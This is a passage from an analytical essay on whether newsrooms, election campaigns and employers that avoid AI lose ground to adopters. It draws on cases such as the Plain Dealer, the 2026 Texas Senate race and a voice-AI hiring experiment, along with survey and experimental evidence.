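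Neither case isolates the AI penalty, because readers would have objected to CNET's errors and *Sports Illustrated*'s invented people even without any AI. The cases do suggest that hidden use often comes to light through bad work. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. An outlet that publishes such articles unchecked gives sources and readers a reason to investigate. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the press (Tobitt 2026, *AI in journalism*).

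Readers can now also use AI detectors themselves. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, reports that people have credited Pangram with exposing AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. If this continues, the chance of discovery will rise even for accurate articles, which favours restraint in the two-competitor model.

An accusation of hidden AI use is not proof of it. On 25 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an opinion essay by a psychotherapist, and readers posted results from the AI detector Pangram that attributed more than 70% of it to AI. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result. Pangram also attributed more than 90% of the text in several of the writer's other recent pieces to AI. The writer denied using AI for any of them and said he knew the newspaper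 prohibits contributors from using generative AI. A detector's low average error rate can't settle such a dispute, because several flags against one writer are not independent evidence. An unusual style could set off the detector every time.

### Declared abstainers and declared adopters

The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom, states in a 2026 editor's note that it "does not use AI to produce news content". Its written policy is less strict and would allow it to publish AI-generated text after rigorous verification and editing. The policy also lets journalists try AI for data analysis, transcription and headlines, but forbids AI-generated news images. The Tribune's motive for avoiding AI writing seems to be partly reputational, because it told its audience in a survey about AI that their feedback shaped how it used and disclosed the tools (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

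The *Kansas Reflector* made a more absolute promise in May 2026, a week after its parent organisation released an AI policy. In *Our pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026), it tells readers that it has never run AI-created stories or columns and never will, but that other outlets may choose differently. This reads more like one newsroom's promise than a restraint norm, which would include disapproval of those outlets.

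CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer*, hired an "AI rewrite specialist" in January 2026. Reporters gather the facts, an AI tool turns their notes into a draft, the specialist checks it and the reporter reviews it before publication. According to the Washington Post report in SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*, these articles carry a shared byline and a note about AI. The note did little to calm the backlash across the news industry that followed a column in which Quinn lamented that a young job applicant had withdrawn. The paper would probably have avoided much of the backlash if it had printed the same drafts under its reporters' names alone.

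The *Plain Dealer* has since been less open about its use of AI. Poynter, a journalism institute, reports that the paper posted AI-made videos, including one with a talking building, without disclosing that they were made with AI. Quinn said the paper used AI because it lacked the resources to make the videos any other way.

A newsroom's policy may not match how its journalists use AI. Digiday's *Journalists are using generative AI tools without company oversight, study finds* reports on a survey of 29 newsrooms in which 42.3% of journalists said they used generative AI tools that their company had not licensed. Trint, which sells transcription software to newsrooms, ran the survey. Editors may know about some of these unlicensed tools, but an editor who promises readers that no AI is involved may be wrong without knowing it.

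Many journalists use AI while disliking it. In a late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 British journalists, 56% used AI at work at least weekly and 62% saw it as a threat to journalism (University of Oxford, *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals*). Staff resistance also slows their employers' adoption of AI. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) reports that 52% of 448 respondents in 86 countries named cultural resistance or scepticism as a barrier to wider adoption. But 61% named a lack of skills, so much of the apparent caution may be a lack of skill. FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers on AI, co-produced that study.

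### Whether caution has cost newsrooms readers or revenue

There is little evidence that AI-using rivals have taken readers or money from cautious newsrooms. The American news site Raw Story comes closest to reporting such a loss. In its undated *Code of Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the site describes AI as generally contrary to its values. But it complains that other publishers "appear to be using AI to get stories to print faster than us", and says that this threatens its business and leaves it no choice but to experiment. It lets AI write background paragraphs and summaries, but requires humans to write headlines, openings and key paragraphs.

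Raw Story names no rival and gives no figures for lost readers or revenue. By its own account, it had held back on principle, not out of fear of how readers would react. A publisher that is relaxing its own rule also has a motive to blame the competition. The words "appear to be" show that Raw Story suspected its rivals of using AI but could not be sure, and in an assurance game, enough suspicion will end restraint.

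There is better evidence that adopters gain something. The Washington Post report credits the *Plain Dealer*'s AI drafting with "boosting traffic". But according to the text in the AI Incident Database, the newspaper uses AI mostly for short, simple stories from three suburban counties. These stories restore some of the local coverage it had cut. If no other outlet was covering those suburbs, the extra readers did not come from a cautious competitor.

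The business site Quartz is an example of how much more a reporter can publish with AI. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on 8 October 2026, and estimated the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day. Most of the articles were rewrites of other sources. No reporter could match that volume without AI, but publishing many articles does not necessarily attract many readers. If it does, the publishers that paid for the original reporting could lose some of their readers, whether or not they use AI themselves.

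Competition may also be weakest where hidden use is most common. Russell and colleagues found the most AI text at small local papers, which often operate in "news deserts", places with little credible reporting. A town's only newspaper has no rivals, so it can deceive its readers about AI without taking readers from a more careful paper.

Any traffic that publishers avoiding AI lose to AI-using rivals is hard to distinguish from the much larger loss to AI answers in search engines, which give people the information without a visit to the publisher. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey had seen such answers in the past week, and that people who used AI for information said they used news less. Search traffic to publishers fell by a third in 2025, according to Reuters Institute figures relayed by the unsigned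 site AI News Dashboard. This affects publishers that abstain from AI as well as those that adopt it. If an abstaining newspaper loses 30% of its traffic while similar AI-using papers lose 27%, only the gap of 3 percentage points could be due to caution, and an editor who attributed the whole loss to caution would overestimate its effect tenfold.

Losing search traffic can also lead publishers to adopt AI. Waugh links Quartz's cheap website to the difficulty of earning money from articles on the open web, and Quinn attributed the Cleveland videos to a lack of resources. Struggling publishers may therefore be the most likely to adopt AI. A simple comparison of publishers that use AI with those that don't could then make caution look profitable only because the cautious publishers were richer to begin with.

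Hidden AI use may hurt cautious newsrooms in a way that would not show up in traffic figures. In the example with unequal competitors, the established firm stayed out only because it benefited from being known to abstain. If readers assume that every outlet secretly uses AI, a pledge like the *Kansas Reflector*'s brings no such benefit. Staying out then yields −3 and following yields −2, so following becomes the better choice. A reliable AI detector would let outsiders check an outlet's archive against its pledge, which could make abstaining worth advertising again.

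## One-sided use of AI in election campaigns

Election campaigns are a clearer test than newsrooms of whether caution loses, because each contest ends on a known date with a published result. In the US midterms of November 2026, which decided control of Congress, Republicans used AI in their advertising far more than Democrats did. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders had predicted that AI would give Republicans an advantage. Democrats then won the country's most expensive Senate race, in Texas, where Republicans had repeatedly published AI-made videos of the Democratic candidate. A side that abstains can therefore win, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI advertisements gained or lost the Republicans votes.

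### How the parties divided

According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, because it worked well with the committee's existing tools. A DNC official said that staff were using more AI this year than before. The party restricted the choice of product more than the use of AI, although with few exceptions it kept AI out of its advertisements.

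Republicans were much less hesitant. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, made more than half a dozen AI advertisements against Democrats, and also used AI to analyse data and find new small donors. In Georgia, the Senate candidate Mike Collins released a deepfake in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff's campaign called it deception. Collins replied that his team was "doing it just like the White House", which often posts AI-generated images.

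The parties differed less in their everyday work. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. Across parties, 83% of political professionals used it at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier, Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

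It isn't clear that Democrats held back to protect their reputation. The operatives in the Axios report worried about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI, concerns that have little to do with voters' opinions. But the gap between the parties was wider where voters could see the result, which suggests reputational restraint. Republican consultants were 1.3 times as likely as Democratic ones to use AI daily, while Republican sponsors ran nearly seven times as many of the AI advertisements that researchers had identified by October. Democratic voters are also more hostile to AI than Republican voters, so a Democratic candidate risks more by using it openly. The two ratios measure different things, so comparing them can't show why Democrats held back, and several motives probably contributed.

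Some operatives feared a backlash against AI advertisements. They told Axios that voters might dismiss the videos as slop or conclude that the people behind them were dishonest. Republicans who used the ads anyway said they were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials.

### Counting the advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, has published the fullest count of AI advertisements. Its first set of figures appeared in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood reports the third set. The party shares are based on the number of advertisements, and the rest came from independent candidates and issue groups.

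| Date | Ads | Spending | Republican | Democratic | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 election cycle. After the midterms, Deck (2026) relayed a total from Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and put the Republican share of the advertisements at 90%. The total probably comes from the Wesleyan project's count too. Deck doesn't name the project, but describes the total as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the project's figure of less than $50,000.

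For the May count, the researchers followed news reports about AI advertisements, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and watched for deepfakes. They also had information from AdImpact, the ad-tracking company that supplied the spending estimates. Their coders had only just begun to look for other signs of AI. By September, the coders were flagging advertisements with visuals that looked AI-generated, and the team then confirmed them.

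The project stresses in every release that the result is an undercount. Viewers can easily spot a video of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but they may have no way to notice an AI-written script or an AI-generated street behind a real candidate. Federal law doesn't require a label, and state laws vary. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two political scientists who help direct the Wesleyan project, blame this patchwork of laws for the many advertisements that carry no disclosure.

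The method also affects the trends. Searching for disclaimers favours labelled advertisements, so the 48% labelled share in May was probably too high. As the coders began to find unlabelled ones, that share would have fallen even if campaigns had kept labelling at the same rate. Some of the growth from 33 to 164 must also come from more thorough searching, but hardly all of it. Twenty of the 33 advertisements in the May count had first appeared since the start of April, when the rapid increase was already under way.

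The party gap may be somewhat exaggerated too. Deepfakes of opponents attract news coverage and are easy to recognise, and Republicans made many of them. If Democrats used AI mainly for backgrounds or voiceovers, the researchers would have missed more of their advertisements than of the Republicans'. But the parties would have been level in October only if the researchers had missed about 150 more Democratic advertisements than Republican ones.

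Democrats also used AI in some advertisements. Between May and October, the number of their advertisements in the count rose from about 6 to about 26, even though their share of the count fell.

The $19.7 million spent on AI advertisements in the May count was only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that candidates and groups had spent on advertising for congressional and governors' races. According to the release summaries in Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), advertisers spent almost $500 million on Senate races alone between 8 and 27 September. If a typical AI advertisement is only slightly better or worse than an ordinary one, its effect would not be noticeable among all the others.

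Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes the advertisements as "warping the unspoken norms of political campaigns". Many more campaigns were willing to run them than in 2024, but there is less sign that the public has come to accept them. Greenwood reports that in an October survey by the consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to using AI to imitate the voice of the campaign's own candidate. A single survey can't show whether these figures are rising or falling, but such widespread disapproval had not stopped the NRSC.

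### The Texas Senate race

AI advertising in the contest began in the Republican primary, where Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, was challenging Senator John Cornyn. In January Paxton's campaign paid for a 40-second AI-generated clip of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who was also running for the seat. Deseret News (2026) describes the clip as obviously fabricated. Paxton won the nomination in a runoff on 26 May with 63.8% of the vote.

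The primary is weak evidence that AI attacks work, because President Trump had endorsed Paxton shortly before the runoff, and endorsements seem to have mattered a great deal that spring. Trump's choice also beat a sitting congressman in a Republican primary for a House seat in northern Kentucky. Deepfake advertisements attacked both candidates in that race, according to a Louisville Public Media report cited by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

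The Democratic nominee in Texas was James Talarico, a state representative and former teacher. Republicans began making AI videos of him well before the general election. In March, the NRSC published a deepfake in which he appeared to read out real social media posts he had written years earlier. One called radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The AI version of Talarico also made invented approving remarks between the posts, such as "So true". The Express Tribune (2026) notes that the label "AI-generated" appeared in a lower corner in easy-to-miss type.

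A group called Citizens for Sanity later showed Talarico as Maria von Trapp in *The Sound of Music*, singing about changing the gender of voters' children. The Bulwark reports that the group leaked that it was putting a six-figure sum behind the advertisement. According to the report, if Talarico's campaign publicly condemned the video or threatened to sue, it would draw attention to it, but staying silent might let it spread unchallenged. Abstaining from AI did not protect the campaign from this problem, which an opponent could cheaply create again.

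Talarico used the line "Made by humans, not AI" to try to gain from being known to abstain from AI, as the established competitor did in the unequal version of the model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, saw a corresponding risk to his opponent, Paxton, from being known to use it. She told Axios in September that Paxton would probably do better to use Talarico's real quotes than to associate himself with "all this AI backlash".

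Talarico won on 3 November by 55.1% to 43.0%. He was the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in Texas since 1988, and Trump had carried the state by nearly 14 points two years earlier (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*).

Cobler also gives several other reasons Paxton might have lost. The Texas House, which his own party controlled, had impeached him in 2023, although the state Senate acquitted him. Republican leaders had warned that nominating him could cost them the seat, and the primary had divided the party. He was short of money in the summer. According to Fortune (2026), Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on advertising between the May runoff and early September, while groups supporting Paxton spent less than $3 million. A fund associated with Trump then put in $10 million, and total advertising in the race passed $112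 million in the three weeks after Labor Day. Paxton himself bought almost no advertisements in those weeks, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of the total.

This arrangement weakens the AI penalty. Citizens for Sanity wasn't on the ballot, so voters could punish it only by voting against Paxton, and some would not have connected the two. A group like this has little reputation to lose, so it can use AI even when the candidate it supports would have been more careful.

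On the same day, Democrats won every statewide office in Texas, which gives a rough idea of how much of the result could be due to AI.

| Texas race | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 55.1% | 43.0% | 12.1 |
| Governor | 52.8% | 45.7% | 7.1 |
| Land commissioner | 51.5% | 47.0% | 4.5 |

The land commissioner manages state-owned land, and few voters have strong feelings about the candidates. If that race reflects the general mood, a Democrat with no special advantages would have won the Senate seat by about 4.5 points. The remaining 7.6 points of Talarico's lead include the effects of his own appeal, Paxton's scandals, the spending and any reaction to AI. Talarico's margin was only 5 points better than that of the Democrat in the governor's race, where the Republican was a well-known incumbent.

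An AI backlash may explain some or none of that difference. The deepfakes may also have worked. For example, if Paxton's scandals had reduced his margin by 10 points and the AI advertisements had restored 2.4, the result would have been the same, and Talarico would have won by more if his opponents had also abstained. Whether he won or lost, the result alone could not prove how much his restraint hurt him.

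Adding up the results of many races would not solve this problem, because most adopters were Republicans and most abstainers were Democrats. Comparing the two groups would also compare the parties, in a year when voters were turning against one of them. Comparing Republicans who used AI heavily with Republicans in similar places who did not would help. Even then, candidates who are already losing may be more willing to take risks, which would make AI look worse than it is. A campaign could get a more reliable answer by showing an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen media markets and an ordinary one in others, then comparing the votes.

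### Uses that voters do not see

Much of what campaigns do with AI is invisible to voters. Some Republicans use software from Aaru, a company that simulates a district's voters with AI agents. The campaign can poll these agents on a candidate or an issue, or test which advertisement they respond to. Another platform, MiroFish, uses polls and news stories to forecast how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would affect opinion. EyesOver scans millions of social media sites a day for changes in mood.

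Voters have almost no chance of discovering any of this, so the two-competitor model predicts weak restraint. The Democrats' behaviour broadly fits this prediction, since they kept AI out of most advertisements while half of their consultants used it every day. Talarico's line was also about what a campaign makes and shows to voters, so a campaign could print it on every video and still use AI to sort its donor list.

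It is unclear what a campaign loses by avoiding these tools. Republicans who have used Aaru told Axios that it reproduces an area's voters well and is much faster and cheaper than polling. One strategist called EyesOver "crazy accurate", but these are all impressions from satisfied customers. Simulated voters could also mislead campaigns that rely on them, for instance by missing a change in mood that has not yet reached the data. A campaign that still paid for real polls would then have the advantage.

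Conversation with voters falls between the two kinds of use, because voters take part but may not know they are talking to an AI. Deseret News reported in May that AI chatbots were already sending candidates' talking points in private text messages. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would start phoning voters to persuade them. A private message is harder for journalists and opponents to monitor than a television advertisement, though any recipient can take a screenshot.

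### What AI persuasion might be worth

Experiments indicate what a campaign gives up by refusing to let AI talk to voters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

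AI should be compared with human canvassers, because a campaign that abstains from AI would still have people knocking on doors. It would lose only the difference in effectiveness between the two. That difference looks large for fundraising, and AI can also hold far more conversations at once. A party that refuses AI fundraisers may therefore have less to spend on everything else, including advertisements made by humans.

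People can give money without changing their minds, however. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured opinion in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

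Covert persuasion therefore seems not to be worth the risk, and a campaign that abstains from it gives up very little. If the gain from adopting first in the model were 21 times smaller and the penalty stayed the same, adopting would be worthwhile only when the chance of discovery was below about 1.4%, instead of 30%. Few campaigns could use covert persuasion anyway, because it requires a chatbot that voters already use for other things.

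Open persuasion is a more serious loss, but its value depends on how many people will listen. If each conversation moves a voter's opinion by 21 points, a campaign would have to talk to almost 5% of voters to move the electorate's average by 1 point. In Texas, where about 9.9 million people voted in 2026, that means roughly 470,000 conversations. The people in the experiment had agreed to take part, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that voters are reluctant to talk to a campaign they disagree with, whether it sends a human or a machine.

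An opinion about one economic policy is also much easier to change than a vote. Suppose, far too generously, that every hundred conversations switched 21 votes from one side to the other. Talarico won by about 1.2 million votes, so Paxton would have needed some 600,000 people to switch, which would have taken about 2.8 million conversations, or more than one for every four people who voted. But in 2018 the Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost a Texas Senate race by roughly 220,000 votes, and on the same assumption about 520,000 conversations would have reversed the result. AI persuasion could plausibly make a campaign that doesn't use it lose a close election, even at a scale far too small to overturn a landslide.

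### New York, Hungary and Los Angeles

The New York mayoral election of November 2025 avoids one weakness of the midterms, because both leading candidates came from the same party. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor running as an independent, ran a television advertisement that used AI to show him doing jobs such as driving a subway train. His campaign also posted and quickly deleted an AI-generated video showing supporters of his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, as criminals. Mamdani, the Democratic nominee, mocked the television advertisement as an insult to a city full of artists and film crews looking for work. He won the election by about nine points.

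But Mamdani had already beaten Cuomo in the Democratic primary in June and was ahead when the AI advertisements appeared, so they can't have caused his initial lead. This fits the suspicion that candidates who are behind are quicker to try AI. If they are, candidates who use AI would lose more often than those who don't, even if the advertisements did no harm.

In Hungary, the government used AI most conspicuously. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies circulated AI-generated videos attacking the opposition leader Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party then won the parliamentary election of April 2026. Orbán had governed for sixteen years, and voters had many reasons to want a change. As in Texas, the result shows that AI attacks can't rescue an unpopular party, but it doesn't show whether they made its defeat slightly smaller.

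These videos may have purposes besides winning votes. FiftyPlusOne speculates that AI videos like those around the campaign of Spencer Pratt, a reality-television personality who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, appeal less to local voters than to online influencers who already support the candidate. Such videos can bring in donations and followers from all over the country, but only people in Los Angeles can vote for its mayor. A candidate might therefore gain money and fame from AI videos while putting off the voters who decide the election. An opponent who didn't use them would then fall behind in fundraising without losing votes.

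## What cautious employers give up in hiring

Large employers fill the same kind of job thousands of times, so researchers can randomly assign applicants to an AI or a human interviewer and compare who ends up in the job. In the largest such experiment, AI interviews led to 17% more hires who stayed at least a month. Employers that refuse such tools give something up, at least in high-volume hiring, but most seem to refuse them for reasons other than reputation.

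### An experiment with 67,000 applications

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applications, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

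The AI voice agent interviewed applicants by telephone, disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
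|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

At these rates, the company would need about 21,700 applicants to get 1,000 lasting employees if people did the interviews, and about 18,500 if the AI did. Most of the gain came from recruiters making more offers. They don't seem to have simply lowered their standards, because 56% of offers in the AI group led to someone who stayed a month, compared with 53% in the human group. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that hired workers did not become less productive.

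The most likely explanation is that the AI asked more of the questions in the guide. It covered at least ten of the fourteen topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of those by human recruiters. Some of the short human interviews ended because the recruiter had already ruled the applicant out. Still, an employer that avoids AI could probably get part of the gain by having its recruiters follow the guide more closely.

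The AI did not make hiring faster. It reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide on an offer, versus 2.6 when they had done the interview themselves. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI and 19 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment companies at once, so a rival that uses human interviewers could win some of them by deciding first.

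The results may not carry over to other kinds of work. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the evidence comes from one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service roles, and doesn't justify letting AI choose whom to hire. Jabarian thinks voice AI is currently best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* A company that interviews five people for finance director cares about their judgement over several years, which a one-month retention rate can't measure. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study, although the researchers had registered their design in advance.

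The experiment also doesn't settle whether AI hiring is biased, since people made every hiring decision. Its main evidence on discrimination is a survey that 14% of the invited applicants completed. About 3.3% of respondents in the AI group felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. But applicants may be unable to notice a biased score, and the question did not cover race, age or disability.

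Jabarian and Henkel compared two methods inside one company, so they measured what an employer gives up by not using AI. They did not test whether a recruiter that keeps human interviewers loses staff when a competitor adopts AI.

### Whether applicants object

Some employers worry that AI interviews will make them look impersonal. Among PSG's recruiters, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse, and 48% expected the people hired through them to be less likely to stay.

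Applicants showed little sign of penalizing the company for using AI, even though the AI agent disclosed what it was to everyone it interviewed. They accepted 92.1% of offers after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, which is not a statistically significant difference. They were about equally willing to recommend the company to a friend. However, they found the AI less natural to talk to, and 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant refused to speak to an AI.

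Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience is one likely reason, because the AI could call at any hour. Those who chose it had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language compared with 3.37. If applicants sorted themselves between employers in the same way, a company known for human interviews might also benefit by attracting somewhat stronger candidates.

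Filipino applicants may be unusually tolerant of AI, since only 19% of those surveyed expected it to affect them badly at work. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,296 Americans who had applied for jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators. One group only had to confirm that they were still interested, and 85% did. Another group had to attend a live video interview, which 68% completed. A third had to record answers to set questions without an interviewer, and only 40% did.

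Within the recording group, Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess their answers and others that people would. Those told AI would assess them were just three percentage points less likely to finish, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applicants mostly objected to talking to a recording screen, whoever would judge them. Recorded interviews also drove away well-qualified people, and women more than men. An employer that avoided recorded interviews would keep more good applicants and could still use AI to assess live ones.

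Employers might lose more by refusing to use AI to assess applicants. Avery and colleagues compared how professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same interviews, then looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting who had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior position. Shortlists based on the AI's scores would also have raised the share of women by over ten percentage points. But these career outcomes measure success in the labour market as a whole, and many large employers use the same interview platform. If applicants with high scores found jobs partly because other employers' software also rated them highly, the scores would look more accurate than they are.

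### Amazon, HireVue and Workday

Employers may also fear that AI will make them look discriminatory. In one well-known case, Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool for rating résumés, which marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Amazon gave up on the tool before the bad publicity, so the publicity can't have been the reason. A tool that favours the wrong people also does its job badly, which is a reason to drop it even if nobody finds out.

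HireVue, which sells video-interview software, is a better example of reputational restraint. The software used to analyse applicants' facial movements as well as their words. A privacy group complained to American regulators in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis. Its chief executive said the feature didn't add enough to justify the concern it caused. HireVue kept its language-based scoring, which accounted for most of the predictive power, so it probably gave up little by being cautious. The commercial tool in Avery and colleagues' experiment likewise scores only the transcript.

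Legal risk is now at least as strong a reason to hold back. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's software, which employers use to sort applications, discriminates against them. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide age claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) presented that decision as a warning to employers.

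More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers made the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

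Workday argues that applicants described the same treatment, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed AI feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, applicants can't tell which employers use AI and may suspect even those that leave it off.

An employer that waits for the outcome of this case, or avoids AI because of New York City's hiring-audit law, is being cautious for legal reasons. Legal and reputational motives are hard to separate, because a discrimination suit also brings bad publicity. A company could clarify its motive by asking whether it would still avoid the tools if the courts declared them lawful.

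### Applications written with AI

Employers that don't use AI still get applicants who use it. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen 45% in a year, and many people attribute much of the increase to AI. An employer with that increase and the same staff would have about 31% less time to read each application by hand.

Employers also learn less from the applications. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term jobs. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Across 5.8 million applications, the researchers measured how closely each letter matched the job description. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written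 without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own got less credit for their effort.

GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so general chatbots may have caused some of this decline. Employers responded by paying more attention to workers' records on the site, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. The researchers found no change in the overall amount of hiring.

Employers may lose less from this than good applicants do. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated that before AI, a letter tailored one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances on the same site as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. In their simulation of a market where letters carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But wages also fell by 5%, which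 left employers very slightly better off despite the weaker hires. A company that pays fixed salaries would get the weaker hires without the lower wages.

These problems affect employers whether or not they use AI screening. Those that avoid it fall behind only if it picks good candidates better than a tired recruiter does, and AI screeners have a bias of their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several language models rewrite them and choose between versions. Most models chose their own version more often than the human one, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

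The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining the votes of several models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. If employers that use AI don't take such steps, their software will reject some good applicants for writing in their own words, and an employer that reads résumés by hand can hire them.

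### How many employers abstain, and what it costs them

Surveys disagree widely about how common AI hiring is. SHRM (2026), the main American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Another 7% planned to introduce it in HR this year, while 31% had no plans to. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers in a national survey said AI automatically rejects some applicants before a human sees them.

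The surveys may be measuring different things. SHRM asked HR professionals what their organisations had introduced, but a manager who pastes résumés into a chatbot might well report using AI in hiring decisions even if the organisation has introduced none. As in newsrooms, staff probably use AI at some employers that believe they avoid it.

Reputation is not prominent among the reasons employers give for not adopting AI. In SHRM's December 2025 survey of 1,908 HR professionals, 67% of HR leaders said they hadn't adopted AI mainly because they didn't know what it could do, according to Rework (2026). JobRipper AI's *The State of AI in HR 2026 Report* (2026), which summarizes the same research, also lists privacy, technical limits and a wish to keep the human touch. That wish could reflect a fear of seeming impersonal or a belief that people should deal with people. Employers may also be reluctant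 to admit in a survey that they worry about their image.

None of these surveys or experiments identifies an employer that lost staff or money because it feared for its reputation. Such a loss would be hard to see from outside, since a vacancy can also stay open because of low pay or a bad location. The possible loss is easier to estimate. Suppose a call-centre company in a rich country interviews 20,000 applicants a year and refuses AI interviewers only because it fears bad press. If the Philippine results carried over, it would need about 3,500 more applicants to end up with as many lasting employees as it would with AI interviewers.

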